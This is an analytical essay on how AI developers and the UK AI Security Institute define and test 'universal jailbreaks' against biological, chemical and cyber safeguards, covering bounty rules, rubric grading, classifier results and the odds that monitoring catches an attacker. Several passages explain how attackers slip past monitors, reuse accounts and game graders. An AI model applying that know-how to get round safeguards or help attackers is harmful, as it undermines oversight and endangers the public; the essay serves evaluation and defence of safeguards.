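Attackers also have to avoid being caught. Suppose monitoring has a 5% chance of noticing each dangerous query, independently of the others. The chance that *N* queries all go unnoticed is then 0.95^*N*, which is about 60% for 10 queries, 13% for 40 and 0.6% for 100.

A monitor that misses 19 queries out of 20 will still probably catch someone who needs 40 answers. This is the best reason to worry less about single answers, since someone who wants only one will usually go undetected but, on the developers' assumptions, won't be able to do much with it. OpenAI relies on similar reasoning in the ChatGPT Agent card, which claims that if harmful help gets through, automated and human review will let the company respond before the misuse leads to severe harm. Reviewers have more time to do this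 when a harmful project takes months.

But the 13% applies to anyone who sends 40 queries, including someone with a universal jailbreak. Narrow jailbreaks are riskier for the attacker because the failed attempts to find them can also be detected. Suppose that each narrow jailbreak takes ten attempts to find, that a universal jailbreak works the first time on every question, and that monitoring flags 1% of attempts. To get 40 answers, an attacker using narrow jailbreaks makes 400 attempts and has about a 2% chance of going undetected, compared with 40 attempts and about a 67% chance for an attacker with a universal jailbreak.

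These numbers are also invented, and they leave out the attempts that went into finding the universal jailbreak. The attacker may have made those attempts from another account, or may have got the jailbreak from someone else. But OpenAI's tests of GPT-5 suggest that failed attempts attract attention. In one exercise, the system blocked testers once every four messages on average. The UK government's AI Security Institute found a jailbreak that got past every layer of safeguards, but OpenAI wrote that creating it in practice would have raised numerous flags and eventually led to a ban.

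The calculation also assumes that each query is an independent chance to catch the attacker, which is probably too optimistic. A disguise that gets past the monitors once may get past them every time. In the extreme case, where the first query determines the outcome for all the rest, the chance of sending 40 queries unnoticed is 95% rather than 13%. Forty unrelated narrow jailbreaks would come closer to 40 independent chances to be caught. A universal jailbreak that the monitors can't recognise is therefore much more dangerous than one that only gets past the live filters.

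Detecting an attacker does not always stop them. OpenAI lists the use of several accounts among the weaknesses an attacker might exploit, and says it has measures to stop banned users from returning. If those measures fail, an attacker who is caught loses an account and perhaps a day's work.

### Does the cost rise "exponentially"?

In July 2026 OpenAI applied the argument to cyberattacks. Its threat model covers catastrophes such as an intrusion into industrial control systems or a multibillion-dollar attack on international banking. It expects that a model would meaningfully help with these by working as an agent, taking a long series of actions with software tools and adjusting to the results. OpenAI says this takes "dozens to hundreds" of turns, and that if each turn needs its own jailbreak, the model performs worse and "the cost to the attacker increases exponentially". OpenAI therefore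 concentrates on universal jailbreaks and worries less about ones that work on a single task.

The company gives no derivation for "exponentially", and on the simplest reading the word is wrong. If every turn needs a separate jailbreak and each takes five hours, 40 turns take 200 hours and 400 turns take 2,000, which is linear growth. The chance of getting through unnoticed, however, falls exponentially as the number of turns grows.

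The claim holds if a failure sends the attacker back to the beginning, perhaps because the system ends the session and the work is lost. The attacker then needs an unbroken run of successes. If each turn succeeds with probability *p*, completing a run of *N* takes (*p*^−*N* − 1) / (1 − *p*) turns on average, which grows exponentially with *N*. With a 5% chance of failure per turn, a run of 40 takes about 136 turns, a run of 100 about 3,400, and a run of 200 about 570,000.

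If the attacker can save the work and continue from the last successful turn, the number of turns needed no longer explodes. A 200-turn task takes about 211 turns on average. OpenAI's claim depends on whether a block makes the attacker lose one turn or the whole session, and the company doesn't say which it assumes. It may simply have meant that the attacker needs much more effort.

Jailbreaks can also degrade the model's work, and the errors can compound over a long task. If the jailbreak used at each turn has a 5% chance of spoiling the model's work, and every later turn builds on the earlier ones, only about 13% of 40-turn tasks will be free of errors. An agent that notices and corrects its mistakes would do much better. A good universal jailbreak may avoid the problem altogether. With blocking switched off, the model's success rate on a set of cybersecurity tasks was 83.0% with the best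 universal jailbreak that OpenAI found by automated search, and 83.6% without it.

The argument is also weaker for cyberattacks than for biology. Laboratory work is slow, so the developer has weeks to notice a pattern and repair the safeguards. An AI agent carrying out a cyberattack can get through hundreds of turns much faster. The attacker still needs sustained access, but the developer may have much less time to interrupt it.

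OpenAI revised its position on cyberattacks two months later in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the company's first model to reach its "Critical" level of cyber capability. OpenAI still gives priority to widely reusable attacks, but its threat model now also includes "task-specific failures that enable a consequential step" towards severe harm. OpenAI doesn't explain the change. A likely reason is that a single safeguard failure is more useful to an attacker when the model can do more of the work unaided. For biology, OpenAI repeated in the same document that it is "less concerned" about a single response getting past one layer of defense.

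### Practical reasons

A developer that tried to stop every harmful answer would face problems even if the argument that attackers need persistent guidance were wrong.

Many individual facts are already public. Anthropic says it did not design its strictest safeguards to block single, commonly available facts, such as the chemical formula of a nerve agent, although the safeguards often block them anyway. A model that repeats what is in an encyclopedia adds little to anybody's abilities, so a test should not count such an answer as a failure.

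Experts also do not fully agree on which answers are harmful, according to OpenAI. The company sorts biological content into weaponization, high-risk dual use and low-risk dual use, where "dual use" means that the same knowledge can be used for good or harm. The high-risk group covers help with designing, modifying or growing a self-replicating biological agent, and OpenAI acknowledges that this includes work on vaccines and treatments. It says some high-risk content may get through because of the disagreement among experts.

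OpenAI mentions this disagreement as a remaining risk, not as a reason to concentrate on universal jailbreaks. It could easily become one, because biologists who disagree about whether a single answer on cell culture is dangerous may still agree that a model has failed if it answers every question on the route to a weapon.

Blocking more answers also blocks more legitimate work. Anthropic says it lets vetted organisations bypass some of its guards because "blanket restrictions" might get in the way of legitimate use. The first safeguards on Claude Fable 5 came close to a blanket restriction in biology. The same concern probably led developers to aim at universal jailbreaks, though this is an inference.

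Developers' test results show the trade-off between catching dangerous conversations and blocking safe ones. On a deliberately difficult set of conversations, the monitor that OpenAI used for ChatGPT Agent caught about 84% of the conversations it should have flagged, but about 35% of those it flagged were acceptable. OpenAI chose to catch as many dangerous conversations as possible and accepted that it would sometimes block safe ones. When Anthropic retrained a classifier to resist more jailbreaks, the share of harmless questions it wrongly blocked in one advanced biology set rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic thought that adding more examples of harmless biology to the training data could probably reduce this.

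SecureBio's tests of two OpenAI models show the same pattern. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66.2% of the requests that SecureBio thought a model should refuse, and answered 99% of the harmless ones. The newer GPT-6 Astra was much stricter, refusing 82.9% of the first group, but it answered only 95.3% of the harmless requests. It still answered about one in six of the requests that SecureBio wanted refused. OpenAI notes that SecureBio, when it assessed the older model, found that such answers vary a good deal in how risky they are. If a single harmful answer were enough to block a release, OpenAI could hardly have released either model.

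## How is "universal" defined so that it can be tested?

A developer that releases a model knowing it will sometimes give harmful answers needs a threshold for how many of them a technique must elicit to count as universal. The published definitions don't set a precise one. Sharma and colleagues require success on the "vast majority" of queries in a field, while Anthropic's safeguards report for Claude Opus 4 uses the phrase "the majority". Anthropic wrote of "a wide range of topics" when it advertised its bounty in 2024, and of "many topics" in May 2025.

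Testers outside the companies use similar phrases. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, calls attacks universal if they work "across a range of malicious requests" for a given model. Elsewhere AISI writes of a range of request *categories*, which is a different test, because a technique that gets every biology question answered but no hacking question would pass the first and might fail the second. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work with developers, Davies describes a universal jailbreak as a recipe that someone can reuse, as opposed to a single toxic reply.

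To turn the recipe idea into a test, someone has to choose the questions, set a pass mark and decide how much the attacker may change between questions. Until then, nobody can use it to award a bounty or report a result.

### Which questions, and how many

Anthropic and OpenAI choose the questions for their own bounties. In its 2024–25 prototype test, Anthropic gave outside testers ten questions about CBRN weapons, worded to reveal nothing dangerous. Its public challenge in February 2025 had eight questions on chemical weapons, and the bounty that Anthropic described a year later has eight on biological weapons. OpenAI set ten questions on biology and chemistry in its *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) and five, all on biology, in its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026).

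The choice of questions strongly affects the results. In the prototype test, four reports got an adequate answer to the hardest question and more than 30 got one to the easiest. Sharma and colleagues therefore recommend questions that an attacker would need answered in a real project. This is difficult in a bounty, because the most realistic questions are presumably the ones a developer least wants to send to hundreds of strangers. For its own automated tests, Anthropic had a biology expert write 25 questions of the kind it expects from attackers.

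The pass rules are also stricter than the definitions. Sharma and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as one that works on the "vast majority" of queries, but the test required answers to all ten. Most people would accept a technique that works on 90% of the questions in a field as universal. If success on each question is independent, that technique would answer every question on a list of five 59% of the time, on a list of eight 43% of the time and on a list of ten 35% of the time.

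A technique can also pass the test without being universal. If an attacker chooses a technique in advance and it works on ten questions drawn at random from the field, we can be 95% confident only that it works on at least 74% of the field, because a technique that works on 74% would pass all ten about 5% of the time (0.74^10 ≈ 0.05). With eight questions the figure is 69%, and with five it is 55%. In a bounty we can't be even this confident, because the attacker knows the questions and can keep adjusting the technique until it fits them.

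None of the bounty announcements includes a round of questions that the attacker has never seen, though there is some evidence that such a round would matter. In the public challenge, Anthropic found that testers who had already passed five questions needed at least 40 rounds of feedback from the grader to pass the sixth. Sharma and colleagues tested their later classifiers against thousands of attacks built from techniques kept out of the training data, but they fixed the ten questions in advance.

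A developer could check this with fairly little effort by having someone else try each submitted technique on a few new questions. This would also show whether people who didn't invent the technique can use it, which is why a shared jailbreak is dangerous.

### One prompt or one method

OpenAI asks bounty participants for "one universal jailbreaking prompt" that gets every question answered. Sharma and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as a prompting *approach*, possibly automated, so the text may change as long as the method stays the same.

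OpenAI's rule is much easier to apply, since anyone can check whether two prompts are identical. But it excludes attacks that swap a few words for each request, which OpenAI also worries about. Its system card for GPT-5.6 describes universal jailbreaks as needing no redesign for each request, and such small changes hardly count as a redesign.

Under Anthropic's rule, someone has to judge how much a jailbreak can change between questions and still count as universal. Four entrants in the public challenge got detailed answers to all eight questions. Sharma and colleagues report that Anthropic counted one of the four jailbreaks as universal, called another borderline and rejected the other two. The borderline entrant had made "nontrivial modifications" for some questions and had fed the model parts of the answer to pass the last question. It makes sense to mark an entry down for supplying parts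 of the answer, because a novice wouldn't know them.

*How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, by HackerOne, which helped run the contest, says that the two rejected entrants had used several individual jailbreaks. HackerOne also describes a universal jailbreak as working "with a single input", which is closer to OpenAI's rule than to Anthropic's. If that description is taken literally, the borderline entry would not have been borderline.

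The looser rule needs a limit, because otherwise "keep trying things until one works" would count as a method that a patient expert could apply to any question. The obvious limit is the time it takes to adapt the technique to a new question, which also determines how much effort a universal jailbreak saves the attacker. Anthropic has measured this time but has not set a maximum in its announcements.

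Attackers can also combine several jailbreaks that each cover part of a field. Three techniques that each unlock a different third of the questions are nearly as useful to an attacker as one that unlocks them all. Sharma and colleagues allowed for this by adding up each tester's best results across all their reports. OpenAI's 2025 bounties offered a smaller prize to the first team to clear all ten questions with several prompts. The April 2026 programme lists no such prize, though OpenAI may still reward partial wins.

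### Fresh chats and tripped alarms

OpenAI also requires the prompt to work "from a clean chat", meaning one with no earlier conversation. This makes a claim easy to check, because OpenAI's staff can paste in the prompt and see what happens. (The phrase could mean a new chat for each question or one new chat for the whole list.)

The rule seems to exclude attacks that lead the model towards a forbidden topic over many turns, which some of Anthropic's testers used. A real attacker has no reason to avoid these attacks. The developers assume an attacker will talk to the model for weeks, and such a person could accept spending an hour preparing each conversation.

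OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) also required the prompt to succeed "without prompting moderation", so an attack that sets off the company's moderation system doesn't count, whatever the model answers. Anthropic didn't limit how often its testers could trigger the classifiers, and it counted people as active participants in the prototype test only if the classifiers had blocked them at least three times.

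Both rules are defensible, but they measure different things. Anthropic tested whether an attacker could eventually get an answer past the classifiers, and noted that outside the contest it could investigate users who repeatedly triggered them. OpenAI's rule counts detection as a success for the developer, which is fair if detection leads to a quick ban. But an attacker who triggers an alarm only on the last of ten answers does not win the bounty, despite having obtained all ten.

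A developer also has to decide whether to count jailbreaks that work because of a failure in the surrounding software. One report in the prototype test seemed to succeed on all ten questions. Sharma and colleagues traced this to a programming error that let through up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged the answer. They did not count it as a universal jailbreak because the classifier had worked. This makes sense for a study of classifiers but not for a decision about releasing a model, since the attacker gets the text either way. Anthropic wrote in its later safeguards report that it recognises jailbreaks caused by infrastructure failures as legitimate vulnerabilities.

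### How much detail counts as an answer

A model can reply to a forbidden question without saying anything useful, so testers need a way to measure the reply. Anthropic compares it with the output of a helpful-only model, a version that the company has trained to be helpful but not to refuse. The method is called rubric grading, and it works like this:

1. Ask the helpful-only model each test question several times.
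2. List the details that keep appearing in its answers. This list is the rubric.
3. Have a language model count how many of the listed details appear in each helpful-only answer, and take the average.
4. Count the details in the attacker's answer in the same way, and compare the result with the average.

Suppose the forbidden subject is bread and the question is how to bake a sourdough loaf. The rubric lists 12 details, including the ratio of flour to water, the oven temperature and the baking time. Three helpful-only answers contain nine, eight and seven of them, an average of eight.

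An attacker then gets an answer that gives the ratio of flour to water, the salt, the shaping, the oven temperature and the baking time. It scores five, about 63% of the average. It passes the prototype test, which required at least half the average, or four in this case. Sharma and colleagues also counted how many answers were about as detailed as the helpful-only model's, and this answer fails on that measure.

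A rubric that gives every detail one point penalizes a missing refinement as much as a missing essential. A sourdough recipe could therefore score well without mentioning the starter, even though the bread wouldn't rise. An answer can also score badly but contain the one fact that the attacker lacked.

Attackers can also exploit the scoring. In the prototype test, some rephrased the question to sound harmless, and others asked for very long answers that picked up points by sheer volume. Sharma and colleagues concluded that grading had been the weakest part of their system, and that many high-scoring answers were much less useful than their scores suggested.

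The later automated tests required a final grader to confirm that the output answered the original question. They also lowered the pass mark to 25% of the topics in the helpful-only answers, with at least two distinct harmful topics. A lower mark makes the test harder for the developer to pass, because more attacks count as successes.

The public challenge had a separate pass mark for each question. Dividing each mark that Anthropic published by the average helpful-only score for that question gives results from 42% for the sixth question to 91% for the second. On the second question, the jailbreaks that passed scored 4.8 on average and the helpful-only model scored 4.4. The jailbreak average includes only answers that scored at least four, while the helpful-only average includes that model's weaker attempts, so the difference doesn't show that jailbreaking improved the model.

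The grader for this challenge was a version of Claude that still had its usual refusal behavior, and it refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall and 10% on the fourth question. According to Sharma and colleagues, rerunning it would have changed the outcome for 0.26% of all submissions. They also note that the grader gave attackers feedback they wouldn't have in real life, where a bad actor can find out whether an answer is good only by trying it.

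Using a model as the standard has two further weaknesses. If the helpful-only model makes the same mistake every time, the mistake goes into the rubric and an attacker earns a point for repeating it. Also, half of the information a strong model can provide may be more dangerous than everything a weak one can provide, so the answers allowed by a 50% rule can become more dangerous as models improve.

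Google DeepMind's safety framework doesn't mention universal jailbreaks, so it offers no pass rule to compare with the others. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) concludes that the model reached none of the critical capability levels, and Google judged it acceptable to release on that basis. To help decide whether the model had reached these levels, experts tried to get useful help from it and compared that help with what they could find on the internet. Rubric grading measures what the safeguards held back, but an answer could match a helpful-only model's in every detail and still add nothing to a web search. The comparison with the internet tests whether the information was worth holding back.

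### The rules side by side

A dash means that the published description sets no rule on that point.

| Programme or definition | Questions | Needed to count as universal | May the prompt change? | Chat and alarms | Detail required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues, prototype test (2024–25) | 10, CBRN | All 10, though the definition says "vast majority" | Yes, within one approach | Blocked attempts allowed | Half the average helpful-only score |
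| Sharma and colleagues, public challenge (February 2025) | 8, chemical | All 8 | Yes, but larger changes made one entry borderline | Blocked attempts allowed | A mark for each question, from 42% to 91% of the helpful-only average |
| Anthropic, bounty as of February 2026 | 8, biological | No single cut-off; pay rises with breadth | — | — | An automated check that the answer is informative |
| OpenAI, July 2025 | 10, biological and chemical | All 10 | No | Clean chat | — |
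| OpenAI, September 2025 | 10, biological and chemical | All 10 | No | Clean chat, no moderation triggered | — |
| OpenAI, April 2026 | 5, biological | All 5 | No | Clean chat, no moderation triggered | — |
| OpenAI, from July 2026 | A "predefined" set | — | — | — | — |
| AISI, definition | "A range" of requests | — | — | — | For a "strong" universal jailbreak, accuracy close to that of an unguarded model |

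In the last of its programmes, OpenAI (2026) made the GPT-5.5 bounty permanent and extended it to newer models. The company promises a reward for a universal jailbreak that defeats its "predefined biosafety challenge", but does not say in the announcement how many questions the challenge contains.

OpenAI's programmes also cover different products. The GPT-5.5 bounty applied only to the model inside Codex Desktop, the company's coding app, so jailbreaks of the same model outside that app were out of scope.

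### Why breadth and quality are matters of degree

In both its prototype test and its 2026 bounty, Anthropic offered more money for jailbreaks that got answers to more questions. Anthropic says paying for partial successes helps with participation and encourages testing. Separately, it treats breadth and quality as matters of degree because, in its threat model, a jailbreak helps an attacker more when it covers more questions and degrades the answers less.

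If someone needs answers to 40 questions, a jailbreak that works on 95% of them leaves two to answer some other way, perhaps with a textbook or a second jailbreak. A jailbreak that works on 75% leaves ten, and one that works on 50% leaves 20. The project gets harder as the success rate falls, but it doesn't become impossible at any of these rates.

Small differences in a jailbreak's breadth can matter a great deal over a long project. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which an attacker must complete a series of steps. At each step, the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer and a 40% chance of getting a partial one. They took the 60% from their most successful tester. If every step requires a detailed answer, the chance of completing ten steps is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. At 90% per step, it would be about 35%.

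The model is only illustrative, as they acknowledge. The calculation above also assumes the attacker gets only one try at each step. If the attacker can retry, most of the difficulty disappears, as it does with the turns of a cyberattack, and getting ten detailed answers would take fewer than 17 tries on average. The model is probably most realistic for novices, who can't easily tell that an answer is incomplete and so don't know when to try again.

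Anthropic also admits that a jailbreak that somewhat degrades the quality of the answers might still be "highly effective", and that it is often unclear whether the degradation is small enough. This is a sensible view of the risk, but it makes such jailbreaks hard to count. To forecast how often they would be publicly available, Anthropic has to decide whether each one qualifies. The count will be lower if "highly effective" means keeping 90% of the detail than if it means keeping 50%.

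### One attack judged eight ways

A hypothetical attack gets answers to six of eight questions. The attacker rewords the prompt each time, and each answer contains 60% of the detail a helpful-only model would give.

People could disagree about whether the attack meets Sharma and colleagues' written definition. The definition allows rewording, but it is debatable whether three quarters of the questions is a "vast majority" and whether 60% is highly detailed. The attack would fail their prototype test because it would miss some of the questions, though each answer it did get would pass the 50% mark and earn part of the reward. It would score zero under the stricter count, which required about as much detail as the helpful-only model gives.

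The attack that unlocked six of eight questions would do worse in Anthropic's public challenge. An answer with 60% of the helpful-only detail would reach the pass mark on only the first, fifth and sixth questions, so the attack would unlock three at most. In the February 2026 bounty, it would probably earn something, and more than an attack that covered two questions, but less than a universal one.

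The attack would not have qualified for OpenAI's 2025 bounties, because it uses several prompts and doesn't answer every question. Even the smaller prize, which allowed several prompts, required answers to all ten questions. The April 2026 rule requires only five answers. If OpenAI had drawn those five questions at random from the same eight, there would be about an 11% chance that the attack could answer them all, but it would still fail because it doesn't use a single prompt. Nobody outside OpenAI can judge whether the attack would pass under the programme that began in July 2026, since the pass rule isn't public.

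AISI might well call this jailbreak universal, since it works across a range of requests. Whether it is a "strong" universal jailbreak depends on accuracy, and an accurate answer can still leave out 40% of the details. In one comparison between models, AISI measured how often each model complied with harmful requests, and warned that compliance doesn't show whether the information is accurate or usable by a novice. By that measure, a jailbreak that works on six out of eight requests looks successful.

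The same attack, posing the same danger, counts as a universal jailbreak, a partial success or a failure depending on the rule.

### What "no universal jailbreak found" means

When Anthropic introduced a later version of its classifiers, it reported "no universal jailbreak yet discovered". Taken literally, a claim like this means that in the time available, nobody in a particular group of testers submitted a technique that met a particular criterion. Such a technique may still exist, and the claim is little evidence about techniques that narrowly missed the criterion.

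In the prototype test, none of the 113 reports contained adequate answers to all ten questions, but nine had more than six answers at half the helpful-only detail. Someone who took "vast majority" to mean seven out of ten could have claimed as many as nine universal jailbreaks from the same data. Sharma and colleagues could reasonably reply that many of those answers came from gaming the rubric. That argument concerns the quality of the answers, and readers can assess it only because the paper gives the full distribution of scores.

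The rules also affect how strongly a failure to find a universal jailbreak supports the safeguards. If attackers can reword prompts, trigger alarms and pass with half the detail, and still nobody succeeds, that is fairly strong evidence for the safeguards. The evidence is weaker if attackers had to get every question answered with a single prompt and never trigger an alarm, because useful attacks could have failed on a technicality. A strict pass rule for attackers therefore makes it easier for the developer's safeguards to pass the test.

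This is why reports that seem to conflict can all be true. AISI says it has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* mentions research that found tens to hundreds of them in two of four leading models, and defines them as working across "a wide variety of harmful queries". Both statements are consistent with a developer's report that nobody has found a single prompt that gets its model to answer every question on the developer's own list.

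Comparisons between companies are therefore unreliable, as are comparisons over time if a company has changed its rule. Between July 2025 and April 2026, OpenAI halved the number of questions, added the condition about moderation and moved to a different product. If nobody had won either bounty, that wouldn't show whether the safeguards had improved.

Developers could make these results comparable by reporting how many questions the model answered, at several levels of detail, under the best jailbreak found, and how long it took to adapt that jailbreak to a new question. Readers could then apply their own cut-off for what counts as universal.

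## What evidence do developers give that their safeguards meet the bar?

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it based its case that the safeguards were adequate on two large human studies, a set of automated tests and a small experiment with novices. Participants in both large studies had attacked earlier classifiers than the ones guarding Opus 4, so the relevance of those results depends on what changed between versions.

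### How Anthropic builds a guard

Anthropic trains its guards on examples that a language model writes from the rules in the constitution. For the first guards, Sharma and colleagues varied these examples, for instance by translating them or rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. They also added ordinary harmless requests so that the guards would learn not to block them. They then chose the score at which a guard blocks.

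That cut-off score is a policy choice. A lower cut-off blocks more attacks but also more harmless requests, such as help with chemistry homework, so a robustness figure means little without the rate of false refusals. The prototype that Anthropic gave to its invited testers blocked too many harmless requests and cost too much to run to be deployed in a product.

Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version and tested it on 10,000 machine-written attacks. Without the guards, 86% of the attacks succeeded, compared with 4.4% with them. The guards increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7% and the share of real traffic it refused by 0.38 percentage points.

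In January 2026 Anthropic described a second generation of its safeguards. The original output guard read the answer without the prompt. Some answers look harmless without the user's question, so the new guard reads the two together. This takes more compute, which Anthropic offset by screening in two stages. The first check uses very little compute, covers every conversation, and passes only suspicious ones to the new guard. It relies partly on the model's activations, the numbers the model already computes while producing an answer, so reading them adds almost no extra work.

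Suppose, using invented numbers, that the first check adds 0.5% to the compute needed for an answer and sends 2% of conversations to a second check that adds 25%. The average extra compute is 0.5% + 0.02 × 25%, or 1%, compared with 25% if the second check ran on every conversation. The first check can raise many false alarms because the second clears them, but it must miss few harmful conversations because any it lets through are not checked again.

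| Version | Evidence of robustness | Extra computing cost | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype (2024–25) | No universal jailbreak in over 3,000 hours of human testing | Too high for a product | Too many for a product |
| First practical version (early 2025) | 4.4% of machine-written attacks succeeded, against 86% without guards | 23.7% | 0.38 points more of real traffic |
| Second generation (January 2026) | One serious vulnerability, and no universal jailbreak, in 1,700 hours of human testing | About 1% | About 0.05% of real traffic |

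The reductions in cost and false refusals are large and fairly clear. The improvement in robustness is harder to judge because Anthropic measured it differently each time.

For the two larger GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI has similarly added classifiers that read activations and can stop an answer partway through. It also scans certain conversations in real time and runs automated systems that look for suspicious patterns across conversations.

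### Two rounds of human testing

In the first study, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack the prototype and estimates that they spent more than 3,000 hours on it. None of them found a universal jailbreak that got answers to most of the questions in about as much detail as an unguarded model would give. This doesn't rule out jailbreaks that worked on fewer questions or got less detailed answers.

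The safeguards did less well in the public challenge of February 2025. Of the 339 people who got past the safeguards on the first question, four got past them on all eight. Anthropic estimates that these four each needed at least 33 hours, and 50 on average.

The 50-hour figure covers only the people who succeeded. Anthropic put the total effort in the challenge at about 3,700 hours, so the four winners spent roughly 200 hours and people who never finished spent the other 3,500. The total works out to about 925 hours for each complete set of answers.

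Both numbers are correct, but for different attackers. Fifty hours is a fair estimate for someone who knows they are among the best, or who can recruit someone who is. For someone who simply decides to try, 925 hours is closer, and most will fail however long they persist. Neither estimate applies to an attacker who copies a published jailbreak.

The difference also affects how well the bug bounty pays. Anthropic paid up to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak in 2025 and calculated that this was $520 an hour for a skilled tester who needed 50 hours. For a tester who can't be sure of winning, the divisor is nearer 925 hours, which gives about $28 an hour. The bounty is therefore rather poor pay for all but a handful of experts. That may be acceptable, since the experts find the attacks, but it means fewer people are looking than one would expect at $520 an hour.

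The first study found no universal jailbreak and the second found at least one, but these results conflict little, if at all. Anthropic accepted only one of the four winning entries as clearly universal, or one in about 3,700 hours. At that average rate, a 3,000-hour study would find none about 44% of the time. The studies also used different classifiers and questions, so there is no need to assume that one classifier was much weaker than the other.

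### How good were the answers?

Anthropic's case for Opus 4's safeguards relies partly on the claim that even successful jailbreaks tend to degrade the model's answers. The main figures come from the public challenge, where Anthropic compared the rubric scores of passing answers with those of a helpful-only model.

| Question | Pass mark | Average of passing answers | Helpful-only average | Passing answers as a share of helpful-only |
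|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4.2 | 6.8 | 62% |
| 2 | 4 | 4.8 | 4.4 | 109% |
| 3 | 3 | 3.2 | 4.6 | 70% |
| 4 | 6 | 6.2 | 8.25 | 75% |
| 5 | 5 | 5.1 | 8.6 | 59% |
| 6 | 4 | 6.0 | 9.6 | 63% |
| 7 | 4 | 4.2 | 6.5 | 65% |
| 8 | 5 | 5.0 | 7.2 | 69% |
| Total | 35 | 38.7 | 55.95 | 69% |

In total, the passing answers contained 69% as many of the listed details as the helpful-only answers. Anthropic writes that the helpful-only score is "consistently much higher", which is true for seven questions but not for the second question.

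The 69% mostly reflects where Anthropic set the pass marks. On six of the eight questions, the passing answers averaged no more than 0.2 points above the mark, and on the last they averaged exactly the mark. People stopped as soon as they passed, because they could move on to the next question and extra detail earned nothing. The pass marks add up to 63% of the helpful-only total, so a result in the sixties was almost guaranteed. Anthropic says that this probably explains much of the gap, but it still concludes that many jailbreaks degrade the model. The table alone can't support that conclusion, because it gives only a minimum for what these jailbreaks could extract. Anthropic could have found the maximum by asking the four winners to keep going.

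The experiment with novices is better evidence. Anthropic recruited 24 people with a scientific or technical background but no experience in biology, and gave them up to 16 hours to write a detailed plan for acquiring an infectious virus. It split them into three groups of eight:

- The first could use only internet search.
- The second had a helpful-only model.
- The third had a model with safeguards, plus a tool that applied a jailbreak made by an expert red teamer.

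Biosecurity specialists then graded the plans. The helpful-only group did significantly better than the other two, and the group with the jailbreak did about as well as the group with internet search. The third group even had an extra day because of technical trouble at the start.

This measures whether the answers helped someone, which a count of details can't do. The gap between the helpful-only group and the jailbreak group is good evidence that this jailbreak made the model much less useful. The evidence that the jailbroken model added nothing to internet search is much weaker. With eight people in each group, a standard test has a good chance of detecting a difference only if it is about one and a half standard deviations or more, which is very large, so the trial would probably have missed a moderate benefit to the novices. Anthropic also warns against assuming that other jailbreaks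 degrade the model as much.

OpenAI later found a universal jailbreak that left GPT-5.6 almost as good at cybersecurity tasks as before. Those tasks were not biology questions, but the result means developers can't assume that jailbreaks generally make a model's answers worse. Some do, so a developer that wants to count this loss of quality as a safeguard has to measure it for each attack.

### From the old classifiers to the new ones

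Anthropic still had to show that results on the older classifiers applied to the ones it was about to release, which it called release candidates. It did this with automated tests.

In one test, one developer rewrote 25 harmful biology questions using many known jailbreak techniques, which produced about 10,000 examples. It then dropped any that were too convoluted for a helpful-only model to answer. The new safeguards blocked 99.7% of the remaining examples.

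That score is high, but it is an average over techniques, so it doesn't rule out a universal jailbreak. The guards missed about 30 examples. If each technique was paired once with each of the 25 questions, a technique that worked on every question would account for only 25 of those misses. A breakdown by technique would show whether any technique did.

Another test used attacks that people had submitted against an early version of the classifiers, but only those that got at least half the detail of a helpful-only answer. The system that had survived the 3,000 hours of human testing blocked 93.1% of these. The release candidate blocked 98.3%, which reduced the share that got through by about three quarters.

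The old system withstood thousands of hours of attack, and the new guards do better on a common set of attacks, so developers argue that they should withstand human attackers at least as well. This is reasonable, but people designed the attacks in that set against an early version of the system. Someone attacking the new guards would look for their particular weaknesses, which the set may not reveal.

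Anthropic lists several reasons for caution. The classifier guards it deploys are smaller than the ones people attacked and are tuned to block fewer harmless requests, so they could be less robust. Some questions are easier to jailbreak than others, and a real attacker might need the easy ones. Few AI products had classifier guards at the time, and attackers would probably get better at beating them with practice, though defenders would improve too. The automated test and the public challenge also used different pass marks.

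Anthropic separately tested what its safeguards cover. They blocked 64.6% of a public question set used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge, and 72.3% of a test on practical virology. Both scores are well below 99.7% because the tests exclude the most dangerous material by design, so the safeguards were not supposed to block every question. They blocked every prompt from one of Anthropic's own trials on planning an attack.

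Bounty participants and other red teamers also attacked the release candidates directly and found several methods that extracted forbidden information. Anthropic says that this information was usually much lower in quality than an unguarded model's answers, and that it had effective fixes for every method. So by the time of release, Anthropic was claiming that universal jailbreaks were rare, hard to find and likely to be of poor quality, which is a much weaker claim than that none existed.

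### OpenAI's specialists and its search by machine

OpenAI made its first detailed case of this kind in July 2025, for ChatGPT Agent. Sixteen specialists sent OpenAI 179 submissions, of which 16 (about 9%) exceeded the company's internal risk threshold. Testers chose what to submit after an unknown number of attempts, so the 9% doesn't show how often an attacker would succeed. The 16 submissions also weren't necessarily universal jailbreaks, because a submission could exceed the threshold without getting the model to answer harmful questions across the whole field.

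OpenAI also inserted known jailbreaks into forbidden requests on other subjects, such as violence and crime, and found that the model alone replied safely 98.7% to 99.6% of the time. The two results are not directly comparable because the subjects were different. But OpenAI and Anthropic both recorded scores near 99% against known attacks, and people bypassed both companies' safeguards with new ones. Such high scores mainly show that the developer has kept up with published jailbreaks.

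The monitor on ChatGPT Agent missed about one in six of the difficult conversations it should have flagged. This average does not rule out a universal jailbreak, a single way of disguising requests that gets all of them past the monitor.

By July 2026, OpenAI had automated much of its search for universal jailbreaks. The automated search on GPT-5.6 used more than 700,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to running one Nvidia A100 chip for about 80 years. OpenAI later wrote that it had improved the system's coverage of the universal jailbreaks that automated testing found.

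The search used an impressive amount of computing power, but that doesn't show whether the safeguards meet the bar. The more relevant evidence is how many universal jailbreaks the search found, and how many more an equally large search would find after OpenAI had fixed the first batch. If the second search found almost none, that would be strong evidence for the safeguards, but if it found as many as the first, the fixes would have achieved little.

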